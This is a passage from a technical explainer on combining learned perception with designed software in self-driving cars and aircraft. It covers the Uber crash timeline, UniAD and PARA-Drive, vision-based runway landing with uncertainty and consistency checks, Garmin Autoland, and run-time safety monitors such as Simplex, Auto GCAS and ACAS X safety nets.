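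Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). The system then had to predict her path, which it normally did using an object's earlier positions and a goal based on the object's class. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object in the class "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions and started again.

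| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
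| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Calculating a velocity requires at least two positions. Each time the system changed her class, the prediction software had only one, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a vehicle or bicycle class lasted long enough to supply a second position, the goal associated with that class led the software to predict that she would move along the lane, although she was walking across it.

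At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer round the woman to the right, treating her as stationary. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer steer round her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a crash required exceeding those limits, the software held off braking for one second in case of a false alarm, then braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

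An earlier prediction could have let the car stop in time, even with those braking limits. From 20 m/s, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car travels 25.7 metres and slows to 15.1 m/s. It then needs another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres to stop. The total is 42 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The car therefore still had room to stop when the class changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, but not at 1.5 seconds.

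### Did perception fail?

The sensors detected the woman in time, and the system tracked her position until the impact. It never classified her correctly, which was a perception error. NTSB gives two further reasons for the wrong predictions. The system discarded an object's history when its classification changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Both were design decisions about how to use the output of perception. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the first as a rule for generating new trajectories, which makes it part of prediction.

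"Perception failed" is therefore an incomplete explanation, because the crash depended on both an unstable label and a predictor that discarded her earlier positions when the label changed. A detector that labelled her a pedestrian throughout might have prevented the crash, since the system could then have predicted her crossing from her measured velocity. A predictor that kept her earlier positions through every change of label might also have prevented it.

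After the crash, Uber changed the rule and added crossing mid-block as a possible goal. When it simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. That version also classified her correctly at 88 metres, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the history would have helped by itself.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

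The label might have mattered less with a different interface. An occupancy grid that included velocities could have shown something moving across the lanes, whatever its class. Learned features could have represented both her motion and the uncertainty about what she was. But the NTSB could reconstruct the timeline only because the system had recorded a class and a predicted path at each moment. Investigators would have struggled to discover from a log of learned features that a change of label erased information.

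### UniAD and training through queries

UniAD, the research model whose planner Look replaced with textbook ones, was an attempt to keep modules with readable outputs without passing all information through those outputs. In *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy prediction and planning in one network. The modules share a bird's-eye view of learned features and pass one another "queries", which are also lists of numbers.

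A module uses a query to collect information from the bird's-eye view. In simplified form, it compares the query *q* with the features *f* of every cell and gives each cell a weight:

weight of cell *i* = e^(*q*·*fᵢ*) ÷ sum of e^(*q*·*fⱼ*) over all cells *j*,

where *q*·*f* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The weights sum to 1, and the module uses them to average the cells' features. A query that follows a cyclist should put most of its weight on the cells around the cyclist. No cell's weight is ever exactly zero, so an error in the planned path produces a gradient for the whole view and for the image network that created it.

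Each module also learns from labels of its own, such as boxes or lane markings. In outline, training minimises

loss = planning loss + *a* × tracking loss + *b* × mapping loss + …,

where the constants set how much each task counts. The readable outputs stay readable because the later terms penalise errors in them. The planning term rewards features that help the car drive, even if no label mentions them. Hu and colleagues warn that tasks which share features can also make one another worse, an effect called negative transfer.

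### PARA-Drive takes the connections apart

UniAD passes information between its modules in several ways, and its designers' results did not settle which ones it needed. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) removed and added these connections one at a time, using replay tests on nuScenes that each covered three seconds of driving.

They first had to repair the test, because under UniAD's rules even the human drivers' recorded paths "collided" 0.38% of the time. The test didn't account for which way the car was pointing, and it divided the ground into half-metre cells, so a car waiting close behind another could count as touching it. With correct headings and smaller cells, the humans' collision rate fell to zero.

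Two of UniAD's connections made its planning worse. One passed noisy lane queries from an early stage of mapping to motion prediction. The other, a final step not used in training, adjusted the finished path to avoid occupied cells and often produced zigzags near groups of objects. Removing both reduced the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13% and the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path from 0.83 to 0.53 metres.

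In another experiment, Weng and colleagues compared the interfaces directly by replacing the planner's bird's-eye-view features with a single module's output, either in readable form or as queries.

| Planner's input, besides the driving command | Collision rate | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Bird's-eye-view features and motion queries | 0.13% | 0.53 m |
| Nothing else | 5.88% | 4.66 m |
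| Motion prediction: boxes | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
| Motion prediction: queries | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Mapping: finished map | 1.22% | 1.59 m |
| Mapping: queries | 0.20% | 0.58 m |
| Occupancy: finished grid | 1.85% | 3.26 m |
| Occupancy: queries | 0.38% | 0.78 m |

The planner performed much better with each module's queries than with the same module's readable output. One reason may be that the queries contain more information than their names suggest. A planner that receives only boxes has no lanes to follow. The planner with motion queries had no map either, but it did almost as well as the full system, probably because those queries included information about the road from the shared features. The table does not include a planner given both objects and a map, which is what a conventional planner would receive.

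Training on the readable tasks still improved the shared features, even when the planner received only those features and not the boxes, grids or maps. In that setup, dropping motion prediction from training tripled the collision rate, from 0.20% to 0.60%, and raised the rate of leaving the road from 0.3% to 4%. Dropping occupancy prediction had similar effects. Dropping mapping did not increase collisions, but the planned path left the correct lane two and a half times as often.

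PARA-Drive, the design that came out of these experiments, places all the modules side by side. They learn together from the same features, but the planner does not depend on the other modules. The car can therefore switch them off while it drives, which made PARA-Drive 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Negative transfer was not a serious problem: with the same image network, PARA-Drive scored 0.37 mAP for detection against UniAD's 0.38, and it did slightly better on mapping and occupancy.

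The design makes the readable outputs harder to interpret. PARA-Drive can draw a box around a pedestrian on a screen, but the box is not an input to the planner, so the planner might overlook a pedestrian shown on the screen or brake for one who isn't shown.

These results come from replay tests and share the weaknesses of such tests. AD-MLP, a planner that uses the car's own motion but no cameras, matched PARA-Drive's distance of 0.56 metres from the human's path. On turns and lane changes, however, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive. *MAP* (2025) reports that removing some perception modules from another jointly trained system barely changed its plans, and suggests that the planner may never have used those modules properly.

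In Look's closed-loop experiment, the best textbook planner beat UniAD's own planner even though it used only UniAD's readable outputs, which also complicates the case for queries. Queries give a planner more information, but a planner trained by imitation may not use it well.

### Four meanings of "end-to-end"

All of this research counts as end-to-end driving, and so do systems built quite differently. The Signal Path's *Same Building Blocks, Different Machines*, by an engineer who worked on perception at the carmaker Rivian, distinguishes four designs:

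- separate modules trained jointly, such as UniAD
- a single network with no language model, where it places Tesla
- a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, adapted to output driving actions, such as Waymo's research model EMMA
- a slow vision-language model paired with a faster network that does the driving.

Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo avoids the problem by using "end-to-end" only to describe training. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he said in an interview that Understanding AI quotes.

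End-to-end systems also rarely handle the whole driving task. UniAD and PARA-Drive receive a command such as "turn left", so other software has already chosen the route. They output a path and leave the steering to a controller, and a car with a stored map still needs localisation. A company can therefore call its system end-to-end while designed software still handles the route, localisation and vehicle control. Tesla's network may do more, since The Signal Path describes it as outputting steering, acceleration and braking directly.

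### What the companies disclose

Waymo describes a system that combines learned and human-readable interfaces. The sensor-fusion network and the Gemini-based model for rare scenes both pass learned features to a third component, the World Decoder, which predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectory. Training signals flow back through all three. The system also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these to check trajectories while the car is driving, to run simulations efficiently, and to score the driving during reinforcement learning. The smaller models in the cars have the same structure.

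Waymo's stored maps, which it compares to a memory, are another input. The company has moved from many specialised modules to a few large models, but it rejects a single network from pixels to steering because engineers could not tell how such a network reached its decisions. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with years of testing.

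In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, describes a similar plan in which a shared network sends its features directly to trajectory generation. Other parts of the network decode the same features into readable tracks and maps, which trajectory generation also receives. Designed limits based on physics, drivable space and safety margins then constrain the trajectory. Agarwal presents this as one architecture for everything from driver assistance to driverless cars, but gives no test results and does not say which GM vehicles already use it.

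Tesla's perception outputs were explicit a few years ago. The programme of Elluswamy's *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote* (2023) lists occupancy networks, lane modelling and object prediction. By October 2025, according to *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), he was presenting an end-to-end foundation model (a large network trained on broad data) as the basis of the company's driver assistance and robotaxis. Tesla's public descriptions do not make clear how much the current network's driving depends on explicit objects or occupancy.

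Wayve, a British company, also promotes a single foundation model for the whole driving task, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could find no explanation of how this sub-system works. It may be a separate source of perception, like Waymo's fusion network, or something else. Weng and several colleagues worked at NVIDIA, but PARA-Drive is a research model and is not evidence of what NVIDIA supplies to carmakers.

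Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, has separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them together. Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, reports that Bosch's technology chief, Mathias Pillin, said the interfaces between the blocks adapt during training. When an audience member asked how readable those interfaces were, he gave no clear answer. The contents of an interface that adapts may become as hard to read as any other features, even if it is still called "perception output".

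### Training together and keeping the outputs

The best argument for joint training is that nobody knows in advance what information a planner needs. A detector trained alone might receive the same penalty for missing a parked car behind a fence as for missing a child at the kerb, unless an engineer assigns different weights. Joint training can derive those weights from how each error affects the driving. It can also preserve information that no engineer thought to include in the object list. Uber's engineers chose to tie motion history to an object's class, and a jointly trained system could have learned a better rule from thousands of ordinary crossings.

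Another argument for end-to-end learning is that its training data costs less. Recorded drives already include the human's trajectory, whereas people have to label boxes. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Yoshida that end-to-end learning takes "a lot less work to get the first 90% working", but he also called it dangerous for safety.

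Keeping explicit outputs lets developers find out what went wrong. Guan and colleagues note that a jointly trained model can be harder to debug than a modular system when it fails, and that when it succeeds, it may be unclear which part was responsible. Explicit objects also let developers test perception separately, simulate traffic without rendering every camera image, and write a reward that penalises collisions. The PARA-Drive experiments showed that learning to produce explicit outputs can also improve planning.

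A planner can receive both an explicit object list and learned features, as Waymo's and GM's do. It is unknown how much these planners rely on the list. Developers could measure this by deleting a pedestrian from the list, leaving the learned features untouched, and checking whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the list is a poor guide to why the car did what it did. Neither company's description of its system includes such a result.

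## Landing an aircraft by camera: a worked case

In a camera-based landing system, perception can pass much less information to the rest of the system than it does in a car. A neural network finds the positions of the runway's four corners in the image, and designed software can do everything after that.

Airliners can already land themselves at airports with a suitable instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams mark the runway centreline and the descent path. According to Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, Airbus aircraft use nearly 4,000 airports, but fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have the CAT III type, which can guide an aircraft all the way to the runway. Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in Silicon Valley, has worked on cameras as an alternative that needs no ground equipment.

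### From four corners to the autopilot

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) describes a three-stage design adapted from one by the company Daedalean. In the first stage, a network draws a box around the runway, and software crops the image to that box. The second stage, usually another network, finds the runway's corners in the cropped image. The third stage calculates the aircraft's position and attitude (its pitch, roll and heading) from the corners, and needs no learning.

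Like finding pedestrians, finding the runway's corners calls for learning, because runways vary so much in appearance. Acubed's *Wayfinding, Day or Night* notes that camera images show runway lights instead of painted edges at night. Acubed's engineers considered hand-written vision rules too brittle to handle this variety.

The position calculation, by contrast, follows from the geometry of a camera. If a point is *X* metres to the right of the camera's axis and *Z* metres ahead, it appears at

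pixels right of the image centre = *f* × *X* ÷ *Z*,

where *f* is the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. The same formula holds vertically. The software knows the real coordinates of the corners from a database, so it can start with a guess at the aircraft's position and attitude, calculate where the corners would appear, and adjust the guess until they match the network's corners as closely as possible. A learned replacement would have to approximate this formula from examples.

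A Kalman filter, like the one on the Delft drone, can then smooth the positions and combine them with motion-sensor readings. Hand-designed guidance software compares the result with the descent path. On a typical 3-degree path, an aircraft should be 157 metres up when it is 3 kilometres from the point where the path meets the runway. Autopilots already correct deviations from the path when they follow an ILS, so the camera only has to replace the ILS as the source of the measurement.

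### What an error of two pixels does

The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, which makes *f* about 887 pixels. From 3 kilometres away, a runway 45 metres wide takes up only 887 × 45 ÷ 3,000 = 13.3 pixels. If the network places the two near corners two pixels too close together, the runway appears 11.3 pixels wide, and

distance = 887 × 45 ÷ 11.3 = 3,530 metres.

The estimate is 530 metres too long. If the guidance combined it with a correct height from an altimeter, it would place the aircraft 28 metres too low and steer it above the proper path. At 500 metres from the runway, the same two-pixel error would change the distance estimate by only 13 metres.

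The full calculation also uses the far corners, but it is still sensitive to pixel errors. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres on a typical approach, mostly along the flight path.

Averaging 30 independent estimates would reduce a typical error of 530 metres to about 97 metres. But errors in consecutive images, like a detector's misses, often share a cause such as haze or worn paint. Averaging does not remove these shared errors.

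### Corners with a stated uncertainty

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to output each corner's position and an uncertainty. For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of scores and uses the same exponential formula as UniAD's queries to convert them into weights that add up to 1. The estimated position is the weighted average of the cell positions. If column 10 has a weight of 0.75 and column 11 has 0.25, the estimated position is column 10.25, so the estimate can fall between cells.

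The uncertainty is a standard deviation, *σ*, for each coordinate. Nobody labels the images with correct values of *σ*. The network learns them from a loss that, in its standard form, is

loss = error² ÷ (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*.

For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 if the network outputs a *σ* of 1, 1.2 if it outputs 2, and 1.5 if it outputs 4. Training therefore favours a *σ* that matches the usual size of the error on similar images.

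Across three standard networks, the mean error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional final layer. All of them processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. For these results, Valentin and colleagues used crops that always contained the whole runway, and they split the images at random, so the same runway could appear in both training and validation. They call for further tests on real images.

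### Two measurements to spare

The network may output a small *σ* for an unfamiliar image and still be badly wrong, much as the detectors were overconfident about unfamiliar objects. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a check adapted from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method used in satellite navigation. A GPS receiver needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error. With a fifth satellite, it can test whether the signals are consistent with each other.

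Four runway corners give eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each. The aircraft's position and attitude make six unknowns, so two measurements are left over to expose an error. The software finds the position and attitude that fit the corners best, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. The remaining differences are the residuals, and the test adds them up in proportion to the stated uncertainties:

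statistic = sum of (residual ÷ *σ*)² over the eight measurements.

If the statistic is too large, no possible position of the aircraft explains the corners well, and the system rejects the measurement. (The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse this comparison, but its text does not.)

The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. With two spare measurements and accurate uncertainties, the probability that a good measurement exceeds a threshold *T* is e^(−*T*/2). A threshold of 13.8 rejects one good image in a thousand, or about one every 33 seconds at 30 images a second. A threshold of 27.6 rejects one in a million, but lets larger faults through. The networks slightly underestimated their errors, so Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing *σ* by about 20%. Without that correction, a threshold of 13.8 would cause about eight times as many false alarms as intended.

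To test the check, they imitated a common mistake in which the network puts the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They introduced this error into every validation image, and the resulting statistics were clearly separate from those of the normal images. This is good evidence that the check can detect one large fault, but they give no detection rates for smaller ones, and an error of a few pixels is enough to matter.

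### Errors that fit the geometry

Some errors leave no residual. For small errors, the eight measurements can go wrong in eight independent ways, but six of these look exactly like a change in the aircraft's position or attitude, so only the other two show up in the test. If all four corners are two pixels too far left, for example, the result is almost the same as if the camera had turned by 0.13 degrees, so the software finds a good fit and accepts it. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. Since one network finds all four corners in the same image, some correlation is likely. An independent heading measurement could reveal the false turn, which is a reason to compare the result with other sensors.

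A network may also find the corners of the wrong runway. If a parallel runway has the same dimensions, its corners fit perfectly, and the estimated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. About 64% of the images in the 2026 study come from airports with parallel runways. Valentin and colleagues painted a small coloured block in the corner of each of those images to mark which runway the network should find (red for left, blue for right and green for centre). In an aircraft, that information would have to come from the flight plan or the crew.

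### Runways from five image sources

The corner networks depend on the first stage to find the runway. LARD 2.0 is a public dataset for training and testing that stage, with about 110,000 images of runways at 260 busy airports. It specifies an operational design domain in which the aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, within 3 degrees of the centreline and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, in clear weather. The images come from three virtual globes, such as Google Earth, and two flight simulators.

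These sources don't agree on where the runways are. A runway corner may be several metres from its position in the database, which is enough to make a label useless. Bougacha and colleagues labelled the threshold markings by hand in 500 overhead images, trained a network to find them in the rest, and corrected the coordinates separately for each source. They also put half the airports in the training set and the other half in the test set, so that a detector could not score well by memorising runways.

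One standard detector reached an average precision of 96.7% when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, and 81.2% when it needed 0.75. It found runways reliably but outlined them less precisely. It had been trained only on runways inside the design domain, and it found just over half of those slightly outside it. Adding such runways to the training data raised that share to 95%, but lowered average precision inside the domain to 87% at an IoU of 0.5, because every detection outside the domain counts as a false alarm in that score.

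A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result. This suggests that a good result in one simulator is weak evidence of how well a detector will work with a real camera. LARD 2.0 contains only computer-generated images, with no fog, rain or darkness, so it cannot be used to measure the remaining gap between performance on simulated and real images.

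### A margin around the runway

If the first network's box cuts off a corner of the runway, the second network cannot find that corner. The usual benchmark barely penalises this error, because a box can overlap the runway almost perfectly and still cut off part of its edge. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) tested two detectors with standard average precisions of 97% and 98%. When they counted only boxes that contained the entire runway, the scores fell to about 1%.

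They enlarged the boxes using conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with an existing network without retraining it. The method uses a separate set of labelled images to measure how far each side of the predicted box falls short of the runway. To contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time, each of the four sides can fall short at most 7.5% of the time, since 4 × 7.5% = 30%. The software moves each side outwards by a margin that would have been enough in 92.5% of the labelled images.

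The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74–77% of cases, and the stricter score rose from about 1% to 53–57%. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels on each side. But a 70% target allows three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. A stricter target requires larger boxes, which can make the corners harder to locate after the software resizes the crop.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled images resemble those the aircraft will encounter. Even then, it holds only on average over all images, so a detector could meet it and still cut off one particular runway on every approach.

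### Runway structure and visual style

All these methods examine a network's inputs or outputs. In the 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues looked inside a network to see whether it relied on the shape of the runway or on incidental features of the images. Their network divides a crop into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so the researchers used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, or features, chosen so that combining eight of them roughly reproduces any patch's description.

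They then compared how often each feature appeared in four of LARD 2.0's image sources. They classed the half that appeared most evenly across the sources as "content", assuming that runways look much the same in every source, and the other half as "style". Some content features responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, while some style features responded to textures and rendering faults typical of one source.

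By the study's measure, the network's final layer relied on content features for 82% of its output, which is encouraging. But a high score does not show that a network is accurate. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80%, and its mean error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. The first network's median error was 1.9 pixels, so about half of the test images had errors close to or above the two-pixel level that the study warns about.

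The researchers also built a monitor that uses the features to decide whether the network has found a runway. It needed only 34 of the 512 features and reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen crop with a runway has a 96% chance of scoring higher than one without. Guessing would give 50%. The test was artificial, because the crops without a runway came from other parts of the same images, with all four corners out of view. Telling these apart is easier than spotting a runway that the network has located badly. The sorting of features into content and style also has a weakness, because all four sources show clear skies, and a feature that depends on clear skies could therefore count as content.

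### ATTOL and its successors

Airbus tested learned perception on an airliner in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project. Airbus' *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020) reports more than 500 flights, of which about 450 gathered video. Six flights, each with five take-offs and landings, tested the autonomous functions. According to Georgia Tech's *The June test of the Wayfinder software was first-ever automated taxi, take-off* (2020), a learned system found the runway, located an A350-1000 relative to it and guided the aircraft during landing.

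In the version that Acubed describes, one network learned the geometry as well as how to find the runway. It drew boxes around the runway and its markings, and estimated the distance and the angular deviations from the centreline and descent path. The engineers used the designed geometry to make the labels, calculating from the aircraft's recorded position where the runway should appear in each image. TaxiNet, a research network for taxiing aircraft, also estimates the deviation from the centreline directly.

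Early distance estimates were usually within a few per cent, but the deviation estimates needed more work. An error of 0.1 degrees is large when the whole range of the descent-path signal is ±0.7 degrees. The corner check is also impossible with this design, because the network outputs only the final deviations, with no spare measurements to compare. For take-off, image recognition replaced the ILS signal in keeping the aircraft on the centreline, and the nose lifted at a preset speed (Airbus, 2020). None of these accounts mentions learned flight control.

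The next demonstrator, DragonFly, added automatic diversion in an emergency. Airbus (2023) describes it as a combination of sensors, computer vision and "robust guidance calculations", which suggests the same split between learned perception and designed control. Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* adds that the system planned a new route around terrain and bad weather, but does not specify whether any of this planning was learned. Acubed expected to need tens of petabytes of data, partly to cover rare events such as an elephant on the runway.

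Auto'Mate, a related project on in-flight refuelling, combined cameras, lidar and satellite positioning with AI algorithms. Optimate, launched in 2023, extends the work to a whole flight from gate to gate and includes an assistant that interprets air traffic control instructions. Airbus (2026) describes both projects and a new landing application that analyses camera images of the runway. The application is meant to provide an additional, independent source of position, but Airbus calls it "far from commercial certification".

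Smaller aircraft have flown with similar systems. According to Future Transport-News, Daedalean and the FAA tested a runway-finding network on eighteen approaches, and it detected a runway from almost 5 kilometres away, although that runway was not in its training data. Landing by camera may not require learned perception. *'Eyes' for the autopilot* (2019) reports a fully automatic landing by a research aircraft from the Technical University of Munich, and the accompanying paper describes its runway detection as "model-based", which usually means designed rather than learned.

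### Garmin Autoland

The Garmin Autoland system lands small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated, and regulators certified it on three aircraft types in 2020. It avoids the recognition problem by using GPS. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that the system chooses only airports with a published satellite-based approach. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight and does not try to land until the signal returns.

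Garmin's engineers told Twin & Turbine that the aircraft follows the descent path by GPS and uses a radar altimeter to time the flare, when it raises its nose just before touchdown. GPS altitude is not accurate enough to time the flare (Avionics News, 2021). For safety, the engineers first made hundreds of practice landings, including the flare, on imaginary runways 5,000 feet above Kansas. On a demonstration flight, the aircraft touched down slightly left of the painted centreline but exactly on the centreline given by GPS.

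Choosing the airport is a designed planning step, much like PDM-Closed's choice among fifteen trajectories. *Emergency autoland system*, the Garmin patent (Barber, Duerksen and colleagues, 2021), describes calculating a "merit" for each possible destination and using those scores to choose one. The criteria include weather, fuel and runway length, and the aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights. Neither the FAA's overview nor the engineers' account mentions a camera or a learned component.

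The system was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* (McMillin) reports that it landed a King Air with two pilots on board after the cabin lost pressure. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) says the plane landed at an airport near Denver.

Autoland can work without perception because satellites supply the aircraft's position and a database supplies the runway's. A camera would be useful where GPS is jammed or no suitable approach exists. It could also address another limitation on the FAA's list, that Autoland cannot detect people or equipment on the runway. Detecting them would require a different network from the one that finds the runway's corners, because an obstacle doesn't change where the corners are.

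## Monitors that check learned components in operation

Engineers can sometimes use a component safely without showing that it always works. They add a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks the component's inputs or outputs during operation and can reject or override them. The consistency check on the runway corners and the X-62A's safety trips are both run-time monitors. Monitors suit learned components because they can work without anyone understanding the components' weights.

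### A simple program that guards a complex one

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort lists, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a short verified routine then checks that they are in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

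Software may be unable to tell whether a steering command is the best one, so Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, is to check where the command would take the vehicle. If a simple, trusted controller could still keep the vehicle stable from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the architecture to a 1998 paper by Seto, Sha and two others.

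Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Engineers designed both controllers, but the complex controller in such a design could equally be a neural network or a person.

In the original Simplex design, engineers have to verify both the trusted controller and the switch. Mehmood (2021) describes a variant that can use an unverified backup controller. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the backup controller proposes a series of commands to follow it, and the software checks that the series would keep the vehicle safe. The software stores each series that passes, and if a later check fails, the vehicle carries out the stored series.

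### Switching in time

A monitor has to hand control to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and its backup system brakes at 8 m/s². It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor runs ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the car can travel up to 6 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to intervene at least 31 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², that distance rises to 56 metres. A monitor that always intervened at 56 metres would often interrupt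 normal driving on dry roads.

ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies the arrangement to aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones, and calls it run-time assurance. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the untrusted function's output, with a trigger threshold. If either crosses the threshold, a switch hands over to a recovery function, which must keep the aircraft within a wider set of bounds. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

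The designer also has to work out where the arrangement applies:

coverage = conditions that a monitor covers ∩ conditions that a recovery function covers,

where ∩ means that both must hold. If a recovery needs 100 metres of height, for example, there is no coverage at 50 metres, however good the monitor is. The aircraft may use the arrangement only within its coverage.

Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level that the untrusted function's job would normally require, but the untrusted function itself need not. One example in the ASTM standard is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, backed up first by a recovery function and then by the pilot. ASTM also wants developers to be able to upgrade the untrusted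 function without repeating most of the approval, but warns them not to use a monitor to make up for a poor design.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force's F-16s carry such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Here the pilot is the untrusted function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or pass out. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, its motion and a stored terrain map to predict whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground. When the margin is almost gone, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft's path is clear of the terrain.

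The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS in autumn 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, could only shout "recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, or about three seconds from impact at its average rate of descent.

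Auto GCAS does not have to recognise anything, because it gets the terrain from a map and the other data it needs from the aircraft's navigation system. The monitor in a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center, another of the standard's examples, does not have to recognise anything either. It ends the flight if the drone leaves a permitted area, so that the drone cannot fly over a populated one.

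### A network with a table of its errors

ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, takes a few measured quantities, such as the difference in altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest, and looks up the best advice to the pilot in a table that engineers compute in advance. Even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers have trained small neural networks to reproduce the table, but one wrong answer could send an aircraft towards the other one.

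Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, combine a network with a table of the cases the network gets wrong. After training, they run the network on every point in the original table and store the correct advice wherever the network's answer differs. In flight, the software checks the stored errors first and uses the network only if it finds no match. Overfitting does no harm here because the network never has to handle an input outside its training data.

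They tested two simplified, open-source versions of the system, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors to store | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

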